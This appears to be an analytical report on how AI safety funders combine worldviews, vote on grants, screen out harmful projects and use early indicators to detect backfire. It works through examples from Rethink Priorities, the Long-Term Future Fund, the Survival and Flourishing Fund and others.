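Open Philanthropy responded partly by funding research into which goals would help, such as work at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It also supported scholarships, career advice and better-informed advice to governments. It backed a few policy goals, including more work on ways to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems and more awareness of how difficult this is. Assurance work is appealing because governments would want to know whether a system is reliable whatever their views on regulation, but a flawed assurance method could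 create false confidence, as safety-washing does. Open Philanthropy thought that even the governance work it most admired had probably improved the odds only slightly, and some doubt typically remained about whether it had helped or harmed.

### One ranking, several winners

Once a fund has scored its proposals under each worldview, it still needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose it is comparing three proposals of equal cost under three worldviews. In the first, transformative AI is near and alignment is hard. In the second, there is plenty of time and sensible regulation helps. In the third, the greatest danger is that a few people will control AI. The fund weights these worldviews at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, according to how likely it thinks each is to be right.

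| Project | Near and hard (0.5) | Plenty of time (0.3) | Concentrated power (0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: campaign for a licensing law | 6 | 5 | −4 | 3.7 |
| B: public database of AI accidents | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| C: campaign to delay large training runs | 9 | −1 | −1 | 4.0 |

C has the highest weighted average (0.5 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.0). A fund that bans any project with a negative score has to choose B. A fund could also require a positive score under worldviews with at least 80% of the total weight, and then pick the project with the best average. That fund would pick A, because C's score is positive only under worldviews with 50% of the weight.

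The last two rules are robustness filters, which pass only projects that look good, or not bad, under several worldviews. They give different results because the ban rejects a project that fails under any one worldview, while the 80% rule lets the fund approve a project that fails only under a worldview the fund considers unlikely.

Small changes in the weights can also change the results. If the fund raised the weight of the second worldview above one third, A would have a higher average than C, however the fund divided the remaining weight. A barely passes the 80% rule, and moving one percentage point from the second worldview to the third would disqualify it and make B the winner.

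The 80% rule doesn't account for how negative a score is, and it selects A, which has the worst score in the table (−4). If the fund decided it could accept a small loss and banned only scores below −2, A would be ruled out and C would have the highest average of the remaining two. So any of the three projects could be called "robust", depending on what the fund is trying to avoid.

The table can also be used to estimate the value of the kind of research that Open Philanthropy funded. If the fund could find out which worldview was right before it chose, it would pick C under the first, A under the second and B under the third. Its average result would be 6.2 points (0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1), compared with 4.0 for choosing C now, so perfect information would be worth 2.2 points. Real research would only shift the weights a little, and it would take up part of a two-year horizon.

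### Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, uses the most detailed public model that combines worldviews to allocate money. The fund splits donations among other funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports a first payout of more than $700,000.

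The model compares whole funds, so a grantmaker can't use it to decide which AI safety project to support. Its AI option is a fund run by Longview. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, for work ranging from engineering to advocacy. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, but says it plays no direct role in Longview's grant decisions and estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently.

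Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the current version, which starts with a distribution of possible effects for each fund. Thousands to millions of simulations produce each distribution, in units that suit the fund's work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering prevented.

Rethink Priorities then defines the worldviews and gives each a credence. The worldviews differ, for example, on how much animals count and how to treat risk. A fund's value is the average of its distribution under a risk-neutral worldview, and is lower under a risk-averse one to account for the chance that the fund has no effect or does harm, as in the risk-weighted formula discussed earlier.

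#### Discounting distant effects

Each worldview also includes two factors between 0 and 1 for each of six periods: 0–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499 and 500 or more years from now. A factor of 1 counts the period in full, and a factor of 0 leaves it out. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade or a future that is smaller than the modellers assumed. The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that any guess about whether the effects are good or bad is arbitrary.

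At launch, Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews. Five of them, which together held 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Like the two-year cut-off discussed earlier, this excludes later harms as well as later benefits.

The model largely assumes that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and that the risk of extinction will fall if humanity survives it. For anyone who counts the distant future, this makes it unusually important to prevent extinction in the next few decades and unusually harmful to cause it.

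#### Distrusting the best results

Some worldviews also discount extremely good simulation results. One "upside-skeptical" profile gives less and less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile, meaning the best 2.5%. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses data from March 2026, gives the formula. For a result at percentile *p* between 97.5 and 99.9:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

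The weight is 1 at the 97.5th percentile, about 0.22 at the 98th and 0.01 at the 99th. The model drops anything above the 99.9th percentile.

Discounting only the best results can turn a project's average from positive to negative. In 1,000 simulations, for example, a project might gain 1,000 points 20 times, lose 600 points 20 times and otherwise do nothing. The plain average is +8. The 20 successes are the best 2% of the results, so they lose nearly all their weight, while the 20 backfires keep theirs. The average falls to about −12. If the modeller discounted the worst results in the same way, the average would be slightly above zero.

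In the walkthrough, Rethink Priorities replaced the risk-neutral profile with the upside-skeptical one and kept everything else the same. The AI fund's score fell from about +1.1 × 10³⁰ to −2.7 × 10³¹. These numbers are enormous because they include all future generations. The score of GiveWell's fund, which supports well-tested health programmes, fell only slightly, from 20,024 to 19,796.

This discount always lowers the score of a fund whose rare successes are worth far more than its typical results, but the score can only turn negative if the fund's simulations include substantial harm. The biosecurity fund's score in the walkthrough also turned negative, but it was only about a fiftieth as large as the AI fund's. The AI fund's modelled backfires were evidently much more serious or much more likely. Rethink Priorities describes the 97.5% threshold as a judgement call and says a different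 one would give different results.

#### Combining the worldviews

Rethink Priorities scores every fund under every worldview, then combines the scores into one allocation. It used nine methods for this at launch and now uses six. Each method allocates the whole budget, and the final allocation is an average of the six results, weighted by the modellers' confidence in each method.

The choice of method can matter more than the weights on the worldviews. In another example from the walkthrough, a grantmaker has $10 million to give away, with 80% credence in the upside-skeptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. One method divides the money in proportion to credence and spends each worldview's share on the best fund under that worldview, so GiveWell's fund gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million.

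A method called Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness instead averages each fund's scores, as the weighted average did for projects A, B and C, so a worldview that produces huge numbers can dominate the result in either direction. It gives the biosecurity fund all $10 million, because that fund's risk-neutral score is around 10³¹ and even a fifth of that is far larger than anything GiveWell's fund can achieve. Using the scores given above, the AI fund would average about −2 × 10³¹, because its skeptical score is the larger of its two in magnitude and also has more credence.

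Nash bargaining avoids this. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* compares bargaining methods to a parliament in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate a fair split. The standard formula raises each worldview's gain over a fallback to the power of that worldview's weight, then multiplies the results. The best split has the highest product. Multiplying every score under one worldview by a million would not change which split is best.

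If the fund can divide its money freely among projects A, B and C, and the fallback is making no grant, Nash bargaining gives about 85% to B and 15% to C. A gets nothing because it does too much damage under the third worldview. Dividing the money in proportion to credence would give C 50%, A 30% and B 20%.

The Cross-Cause Fund's model assumes a total budget of $200 million and allocates it $2 million at a time. Each time a fund receives money, its score for the next $2 million falls, because its best opportunities probably already have funding. Another fund may then rank above it.

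#### What the model misses about harm

Extra money for a project can do less good because it is less likely to succeed or because it is more likely to do harm. Suppose the first $2 million has a 20% chance of gaining 100 points, for an expected effect of 20, and the next $2 million has an expected effect of only 10. The chance of success may have fallen to 10%, or it may still be 20% but with an added 10% chance of losing 100 points. A funder who counts losses double would score the first case at 10 and the second at zero. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

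The second case is a realistic worry in AI policy, where a new group may lobby the same few officials as existing groups. Rethink Priorities also notes that one bad intervention can harm related ones. It thinks this problem may matter most for AI grantmakers, because several organisations often try to influence policy in the same places.

The risk of harming other groups can make an additional policy group much less valuable than it looks. Suppose each group does 6 points of good, but a new one has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that wipes out the work of all the others. With four others, the expected damage is 1.2 points (5% of 24), and the new group is still worth funding. With 20 others, the expected damage is 6 points, which cancels out the new group's own benefit.

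Indirect effects are missing too, though Rethink Priorities hopes to add them later this year. According to the same page, most inputs are single best guesses, but the methodology page's discussion of the far future describes distributions for all of them. Rethink Priorities is still preparing a detailed analysis of how much the inputs affect the results.

For an AI safety grantmaker, though, the main limitation is that the model uses the same distribution for the AI fund under every worldview. The worldviews differ on animals, risk and the distant future, but any beliefs the modellers hold about regulation or the concentration of power are built into that one distribution. A grantmaker who wanted to test those beliefs would need to estimate a separate distribution for each worldview.

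The launch version included one adjustment for the possibility that AI will soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities reduced the value of all non-AI funds by 40%, a figure it chose after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. Raising the reduction to 90% didn't increase AI's share of the money much, because attitudes to risk and diminishing returns still limited that share. The current version lets users adjust each fund separately.

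### Objections to robustness filters

A filter removes projects whose high rank depends on one uncertain estimate. Project C leads the table of three projects only because it scores 9 under one worldview. If the true figure is 8, its average drops to 3.5 and A moves ahead. The optimiser's curse is another reason to distrust a very high score under one worldview. A fund that avoids projects other reasonable people consider harmful is also less likely to provoke another donor into funding an opposing campaign.

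A project can pass a filter against negative scores because it has too little influence to do much harm. Imagine a policy institute that does 3 points of good under every worldview. Its influence on legislators adds 8 points if its favoured policy is right and subtracts 8 if it is wrong, so it scores +11 or −5 and the filter excludes it. If it cut back its briefings and lost three quarters of its influence, it would score +5 or +1 and pass. A fund that is 70% confident in the policy would expect 6.2 points from the influential version and 3.8 from the weaker one, so applying the filter lowers the good it can expect to do by 2.4 points.

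Karnofsky thinks that almost anything touching policy centralises or decentralises power. If he is right, nearly every project with much influence on policy will look bad to someone.

Which projects the ban excludes also depends on how finely the fund divides its worldviews. Suppose it merged the second and third worldviews in the table into one, "transformative AI isn't close", with a weight of 0.5. A's score there would be 1.4, the weighted average of 5 and −4. A would then have no negative scores and would beat B, although neither the project nor the fund's beliefs had changed. Dividing worldviews more finely has the opposite effect, so the ban excludes more projects when a fund thinks more carefully about how its beliefs could be wrong.

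Adding a worldview with very little weight can change the result just as much. Someone might believe that publicising AI accidents will cause a panic and delay medical treatments, and so give the accident database (B) a score of −1. If the fund includes this worldview at 1%, B's average falls only from 1.8 to about 1.77, but the ban now excludes all three projects. The 80% rule is much less sensitive to such additions because it uses the weights.

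So it matters who chooses the worldviews. One commenter on the launch of the Cross-Cause Fund worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that this could influence the model's many subjective choices. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed that description of the team. He doubted that any effective altruism organisation, including his own, was unbiased on the question, and said that publishing the assumptions lets critics point to specific mistakes. Another commenter objected that the model gave too much weight to consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter morally) and left out his preferred moral theory. Publishing the assumptions makes a missing worldview easier to spot, but someone still has to decide whether to add it.

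Another problem is that a ban on negative scores compares each project with doing nothing, not with the next-best grant. If that grant is worth 2 points under every worldview, B's scores relative to it are 0, 0 and −1, so the ban now rules out B, the only project it had allowed. The weighted average still ranks the projects in the same order, because subtracting 2 from every score lowers each project's average by 2.

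Applying the filter to all the fund's grants together reduces some of these problems. Suppose the fund can afford two of the three projects and their effects simply add up. B and C would then have combined scores of 11, 1 and 0. None of these totals is negative, although C fails the ban by itself. A and C have a higher combined average (7.7, compared with 5.8 for B and C), but they would score −5 under the third worldview.

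A grantee can also use a negative score to see what to change. A's −4 comes from the fear that licensing will leave a few large companies in control. Suppose the campaign exempted small developers, making the law slightly weaker but less likely to entrench those companies, and A's scores became 5, 4 and 1. Its average would rise from 3.7 to 3.9, almost as high as C's, and even the strictest ban would not exclude it.

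## How funds score, vote on and screen out risky grants

A fund can bring different worldviews into a decision by asking several people who disagree about regulation or timelines to read the same application, then combining their votes. This doesn't require a table of worldviews. The rule for combining the votes determines how many readers have to see a danger before the fund rejects the project.

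### Scores from −5 to +5

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed this year, explained its voting system to donors in 2023. Each application went to a principal investigator, a fund manager who considered its benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. It then rose to 2.9 because the fund was receiving more good applications and less money.

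Managers mostly tried to judge how likely a grant was to reach the threshold, and they scored less precisely when the answer was obvious. The scores weren't cost-effectiveness estimates, so a 4 didn't mean twice as much good as a 2, and nobody could infer from an average score how likely the managers thought harm was.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Two votes of 5 and one of −1 average 3, the same as three votes of 3, even though the −1 comes from someone who expects the grant to do harm. The fund promised never to pay for projects it believed were "net harmful in expectation", however much money it raised. But under an averaging rule, it can fund a project that one manager believes is net harmful if the others score it highly enough.

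Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections. This implies that the fund rejected about a quarter of applications without a full assessment. These rates don't separate applications that looked dangerous from those that merely looked unpromising.

### How a doubter votes

A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm even if it were free, but in practice the fund's managers used negative scores differently.

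One manager said they usually gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly net negative but not especially worrying, which made it easier for colleagues who were more confident in the grant to outvote them. If the manager was confident that a grant had no net value, they gave it a zero, so a grant they suspected of doing slight harm could score higher.

Another manager did give negative scores, but when unsure would offer to change or delete the vote if others felt strongly. This manager recalled that the fund had briefly tried weighted voting and dropped it, but did not remember why.

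These habits can decide whether a grant goes ahead. Suppose three managers score a project 4 and a fourth thinks it is slightly harmful. If the fourth votes −1, the average is 2.75 and the project fails at a threshold of 2.9. If the fourth votes +1, the average is 3.25 and it passes. Deleting the fourth vote would raise the average to 4.

The doubter's power to stop this project also depends on the threshold. At 2.9, any score of −0.4 or lower is enough, but at 2.5 the score must be −2 or lower, and at 2.0 it must be −4 or lower. Because the threshold fell as donors gave more money, a single manager then had to object more strongly to stop a grant. An objection also has less effect when more managers vote. If eight managers vote 4, even a −5 from a ninth leaves the average at 3.

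A low positive vote is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, since someone who is barely worried should have less influence than someone who has found a serious problem. But it looks the same as mild approval, so colleagues may not realise there is a doubt to discuss.

It also makes past mistakes harder to study. In a Q&A with donors, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) suggested reviewing past grants whose scores had varied widely, which might show whether the fund should require more consensus or support anything that at least one manager was excited about. In the example above, changing the −1 to a +1 reduces the standard deviation of the votes from 2.2 to 1.3, so the grant is less likely to stand out in such a review.

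A fund could ask each manager for a score and, separately, a probability of harm. A manager with doubts could then vote +1 and record a 55% probability of harm, and the fund could require a discussion whenever any manager's probability was above, say, 30%.

### Screens for large harms

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund uses the same scale. According to *Our grantmaking process*, its threshold is likely to be between 2.5 and 3. The fund also tries to screen out grants that are too likely to do serious harm, especially by speeding up AI progress or safety-washing.

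The published process doesn't include a separate vote on these harms. After the managers approve a grant, other reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law, and almost every grant passes. Screening for harm therefore seems to happen through the managers' scores. A manager who fears safety-washing has to give a score low enough to block the grant, or persuade colleagues to lower theirs.

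The other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. This saves time and gives them more information, but their votes aren't independent. If the investigator has overlooked how an AI company might use a training method, the others may overlook it too. The fund could ask one manager to score the application before reading the assessment, though this would take some extra work.

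Legal and reputational concerns can also rule out a grant before anyone scores it. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote when it closed that some of the grants that excited him most had been legally complex or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Over time he let those difficulties shape what he was willing to consider. He thought this trade-off was reasonable for the centre but did not want to keep making it. This kind of screen protects the host organisation but can miss a harmful grant that is simple to administer.

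*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives no scoring scale, voting rule or harm threshold for the successor fund, though EA Funds' general advice to avoid net-negative grants presumably applies. The fund will have to interpret that advice soon, because EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists advocacy and demonstration projects among the work the fund supports, and both can attract harmful attention. The fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, the first of them before the end of the year.

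### Funding what one person likes

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators called recommenders each describe how valuable additional money would be to an applicant. A simulation then directs each recommender's share of the budget to whatever that person values most at the margin. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021) explains that the process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than those that everyone is excited about.

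The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results show how much a few recommenders can matter. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the six on the Main Track. The Main Track recommenders may have preferred other groups or expected someone else to fund the institute, so the smaller amount doesn't show that they thought it was harmful.

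In 2025 the fund also used a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's valuations. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI. Averaging gives more weight to broad support, but it takes account of harm only if recommenders can enter negative values. Suppose one of six recommenders values a grant at 12, four value it at zero, and the sixth thinks it would do 12 points of harm. The average is zero if the sixth can enter −12, but 2 if the lowest value allowed is zero.

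A recommender from an earlier $9.6 million round complained that the process barely distinguished a project that wasn't very good from one that was "actively terrible", and suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that the others could see. It is unclear from the 2025 announcement whether they can do this now. They can still argue against a project in meetings, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

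In *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators rank projects by priority, and funders decide which evaluators to follow. Evaluators don't fund projects they consider harmful, just as they don't fund ones that seem useless, but nobody can block another funder's grant. Oliver Habryka expects participants to disagree strongly about some projects and wants them to be able to criticise each other's plans while still sharing the cost of projects they all like.

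Evaluators on the platform normally earn 2% of the money that funders give on their recommendations, so an evaluator who recommends a $500,000 grant earns $10,000. Persuading everyone else that the grant would do harm earns nothing directly, although good warnings may win an evaluator more trust and a larger budget in later rounds.

Funders on *Lightcone Commons* can also give budgets to individuals who make grants immediately, without waiting for a round. The funder chooses whether to review these grants personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let them go out as soon as possible. If the next round allocates money to the same project, that money first refills the individual's budget. Someone who funds a project that nobody else wants will therefore usually have less to give later, but the project will already have the money.

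Manifund, another funding platform, also lets individuals called regrantors make grants on their own. One of them, Joel Becker, provided the entire $150,000 raised by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney. He explained his view in a public comment that he said colleagues had heavily influenced, so even a grant made by one regrantor may draw on other people's judgment.

### Investigators and informal rankings

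Longview relies more on written investigations than on votes. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) evaluated one of Longview's funds on behalf of Giving What We Can, which had helped create the fund. Longview's internal reasoning discussed possible downsides or the case against the grant in almost every case where he could read it. When Longview went ahead, the grant investigator explained why the case in favour was stronger.

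Longview had no fixed measure of benefit and no set threshold. It ranked its options informally and funded the best ones, an approach it considered workable because it made relatively few grants. Informal ranking lets an investigator give a serious danger as much weight as it deserves, whereas a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund could not give a score below −5. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Longview treats similar dangers alike.

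Townsend saw only one proposal that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined, which is too few to tell how often fear of harm stops a grant. Donors knew even less, because the fund's public reports left out the downsides. Giving What We Can had written those reports, and Townsend accepted much of the blame on its behalf.

At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant may need approval from only the main investigator and one other person. If each had an independent 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, both would make the mistake 4% of the time. The figure is probably closer to 20% when the second person relies mainly on the investigator's account.

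### The unilateralist's curse

A careful vote inside one fund doesn't help much if a rejected applicant can go to another. Suppose five funders independently assess a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all five see the danger is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one funds it.

When any member of a group can act alone, whoever acts tends to be the person who most overestimated the benefits. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when everyone involved is well-meaning and fairly competent, and adding more funders makes it worse.

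Requiring several funders to agree makes a large difference. The table assumes that each funder also has an 80% chance of recognising a good project:

| Funders who must agree | Chance a harmful project gets funded | Chance a good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

How many funders should have to agree on a grant depends on how much harm the bad projects would do. Suppose 90 of 100 projects would each do 10 points of good. If the other ten would each do 10 points of harm, requiring two funders to agree gives the highest total, about 868 points. If the ten would each do 100 points of harm, requiring three gives the highest total, about 790 points, while letting any one funder act alone gives about 227.

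These figures hold only if the funders make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same adviser, they will all be right or all be wrong, and a harmful project has a 20% chance of getting funded whichever rule they use. When funders share advisers, a majority vote is much less protective than the table shows.

If a project needs $2 million and no funder will give more than $700,000, at least three have to agree, which also helps guard against funding a harmful project. A $5,000 project lacks this safeguard because one funder can pay for it alone.

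A funder who likes a project that four others have rejected should take their judgement seriously. If 90% of projects are good and funders make errors at the rates above, a project that one funder approves and four reject has only about a 12% chance of being good. This applies only if the four rejected it because they thought it was harmful. Funders also turn down many good projects because they lack money or specialise in something else.

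### The cost of vetoes

If each of five funders has a veto, a project goes ahead only when all five agree. This stops nearly every harmful project, but it also stops two thirds of the good ones, because each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly seeing harm. If it takes two objections to block a project, 74% of good projects go ahead, and a harmful project still has less than a 1% chance of being funded.

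Vetoes cause more trouble when people disagree about values or politics. A funder convinced that regulation concentrates power will veto every licensing campaign, however good the evidence that it will succeed. Other funders may respond by vetoing that person's favourite projects, or by leaving the group and acting alone, which brings back the original problem.

In the $9.6 million round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a weaker kind of veto that let any recommender keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still get the money. The recommenders soon realised that anyone who didn't use this power would appear to endorse the grant, and they agreed unanimously to give up the power. They also had an "ultimatum" for extreme cases, but nobody used it.

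Persuasion had more effect. Recommenders often dropped grants they had first considered making when their colleagues thought the grants were harmful. Later, in its 2022 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed some grants as "controversially recommended", which at least lets other donors know that the evaluators disagreed.

A fund can also let one objection delay a grant without blocking it. The objector would have to explain the danger in writing, and someone who hadn't worked on the application would review it. If the reviewer disagreed with the objection, the ordinary vote would stand. The review adds a few days, so a fund that wants to move quickly might use it only for harms that would be hard to reverse.

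### Sharing doubts about applicants

When only one of five funders notices a danger and declines to fund a project, another may still fund it. If each of the other four has a 20% chance of making that mistake, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. If the first funder explains the danger to the others, and this cuts each one's chance of making the mistake to 5%, the chance that at least one funds the project falls to about 19%.

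Longview shares some of its reasoning with other funders and receives some of theirs, though Townsend saw mostly indirect evidence of this. *Lightcone Commons* is building such sharing into its software. Evaluators can keep an assessment private, show it to chosen people, or share it with everyone on the platform except applicants. By default, other funders and evaluators can see which projects an evaluator has prioritised.

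Funders are much more reluctant to criticise applicants publicly. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds in 2020, told donors to the Long-Term Future Fund that some of its April 2019 grants hadn't been good. He wouldn't say which, because criticism might harm the recipients, so donors and other funders couldn't learn from the specific mistakes.

Private warnings can be unfair in a different way, because an applicant who never hears a rumour can't correct it. Linch Zhang, who helped write the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its process, said that rumours of questionable behaviour could count against a borderline applicant even if they weren't serious enough for a formal investigation. A funder can't always wait for proof. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders to give the organisations they evaluate some feedback, which helps if they include the concern in it.

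Rumours also seem more convincing as they spread. Suppose 10% of applicants would cause serious trouble, and a funder is twice as likely to hear a warning about one of them as about any other applicant. One warning raises the probability of serious trouble from 10% to about 18%, and three independent warnings raise it to about 47%. If all three warnings come from the same person, the probability should stay at about 18%.

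Sharing the details of some doubts is dangerous. Explaining how a company could use a training method to build a more powerful model, for example, might give someone the idea. A funder can instead warn that the method may speed up AI development and offer the details only to a reviewer the other funders trust. When the doubt is about a person's conduct, it helps to share what happened and who reported it, with the source's permission, so that other funders can tell whether they have already heard the same story.

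## What makes an early sign of backfire informative

Once a fund has paid for a project, it can learn from events as well as from its reviewers' opinions. It may notice that legislators are turning against a campaign, or that AI companies are using a new training method in their products. Events like these can be leading indicators, which are observable signs that appear before the final effect and change the estimated probability of harm.

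An early sign of backfire is useful if it is more likely to appear when the project is harmful than when it isn't. Many worrying signs are about as likely either way, so they don't change the probability of harm much. A useful sign also appears well before the two years are up. The fund needs a way to compare it with what would have happened without the grant, and the grantee shouldn't be able to game it easily.

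### How far an alarm should move the estimate

An indicator's sensitivity is how often it fires when a project is harmful. Its false-alarm rate is how often it fires when the project isn't. Bayes' rule combines the two with the prior, which is the probability of harm before anyone checks the indicator:

probability of harm after an alarm = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

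Suppose the prior probability of harm is 15%, the sensitivity 60% and the false-alarm rate 10%. Out of 1,000 such projects, 150 are harmful and 90 of those set off the alarm. Another 85 alarms come from the 850 projects that aren't harmful. So 90 of the 175 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the probability of harm to 51%. The alarm doesn't go off for the other 825 projects, of which 60 are harmful, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to 7%.

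Even a fairly good indicator therefore leaves the fund with roughly even odds of harm after an alarm, but that may be enough to change a decision. With a 15% probability of harm, the training method from the earlier examples scores 8 points, just below the course for officials at 10. If the indicator gives no information about the method's benefit, the method's score rises to about 14 points when there is no alarm and falls to about −21 when there is one.

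With the same 15% prior, other indicators give these results:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Probability of harm after an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
| 60% | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| 60% | 30% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 61% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 14% |

An alarm is stronger evidence of harm when the indicator rarely gives false alarms. Higher sensitivity mostly makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring. The probability of harm after an alarm also depends on how likely harm was to begin with. If a project has a 2% prior probability of harm, an alarm from the first indicator in the table raises it to only 11%.

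Funders will usually have to guess these rates because they have few confirmed backfires to test an indicator against. They can still discard signs that would appear whether or not a project backfires. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for intelligence analysts, recommends listing the possible scenarios, rating how likely each sign is to appear in each one, and dropping signs that fit several. One example lists signs that a single gang controls an area, including a decline in reports of gang violence. Good policing could also cause that decline, so an analyst needs other signs from the list, such as merchants all paying protection money to the same gang. Press coverage of a policy campaign has the same weakness, since it rises whether the campaign works or provokes a backlash.

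### Harm that appears late

Suppose harmful campaigns do their damage slowly, and only a fifth of them show any sign of it within two years. Of that fifth, 60% set off the indicator. The rest look like harmless projects, so only 10% of them set it off. The indicator's sensitivity over two years is then only 20% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%), as in the last row of the table.

A fund that sees no problems after two years can now lower its estimate of the probability of harm only from 15% to just under 14%, so it has learned almost nothing about whether the campaign is harmful.

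A fund may also hear about a harm some time after it first becomes visible. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a January 2022 grant for water-treatment dispensers. GiveWell predicted a 60% chance that its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it hadn't updated the estimate by then because it didn't have enough new data. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines.

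Training programmes have a similar problem. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a staff member at MATS, a research fellowship, said that its most important results typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends. If a fellowship starts three months after the fund pays and lasts three months, those results will appear 12 to 24 months after the payment.

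A fund can look for a sign earlier in the chain of events, but early signs tend to be worse at distinguishing backfire from success. For example, AI companies have to adopt a training method before it can either speed up their work or make their models easier to supervise, so adoption comes early in both cases.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* measures how informative early signs are about a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions about possible events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question's score depended on both estimates, so a question about a shocking but very unlikely event scored badly.

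The most informative question about events before 2030 asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored only 3.55% of the maximum. Even so, the interview-based questions about events before 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

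The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supports the same conclusion. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the most informative events they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. A grant's near-term effects may be easier to judge than the fate of humanity, but a funder who cares mainly about the far future shouldn't expect a sign that appears within two years to resolve much of their uncertainty.

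### Separating the grant from everything else

AI progress, lobbying and public opinion all change for many reasons. Suppose support for AI regulation falls among one party's voters while a fund's campaign is running. If such a fall happens 60% of the time when a campaign is harmful and 50% of the time otherwise, seeing it raises the probability of harm from 15% to only about 17%.

The fund can compare support for AI regulation with support for regulation on a matched topic that the campaign didn't touch. If support for AI rules fell by 8 points and support for online privacy rules fell by 6, the campaign may be responsible for at most 2 points, which could be noise. This comparison fails if the campaign put voters off technology regulation in general, because support for both would then fall together and hide the harm.

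The natural comparison for people who complete a training programme is with rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of that information is public. A fund worried about harm could also check who has gone to work on making AI systems more capable.

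Small cohorts make it difficult to tell whether a programme led participants into capabilities work. If 6 of 30 participants and 3 of 30 applicants who narrowly missed a place went into capabilities work, the difference could easily be chance. If ten programmes pooled their data and found 60 of 300 against 30 of 300, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance.

A comparison of borderline applicants can also miss what happens to the strongest ones. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised the same possibility about fellowships, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found an AI safety role without one. Harm may be spread just as unevenly across participants. One graduate who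 starts a company that speeds up AI could outweigh the rest of the cohort, and the applicants who were narrowly rejected may include nobody comparable.

The method has produced surprises in other fields. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly won or missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The near misses received $0.29 million less per person from the agency over the next five years, yet later performed better. A funder that surveyed only its winners couldn't have discovered this. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the output of medical researchers in Russia, so one programme's result may not apply to another.

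*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* notes that comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works best when a funder follows the order of the scores. If a programme often skips high scorers to pick people who suit a particular mentor, the two groups may differ from the start, which would weaken the comparison.

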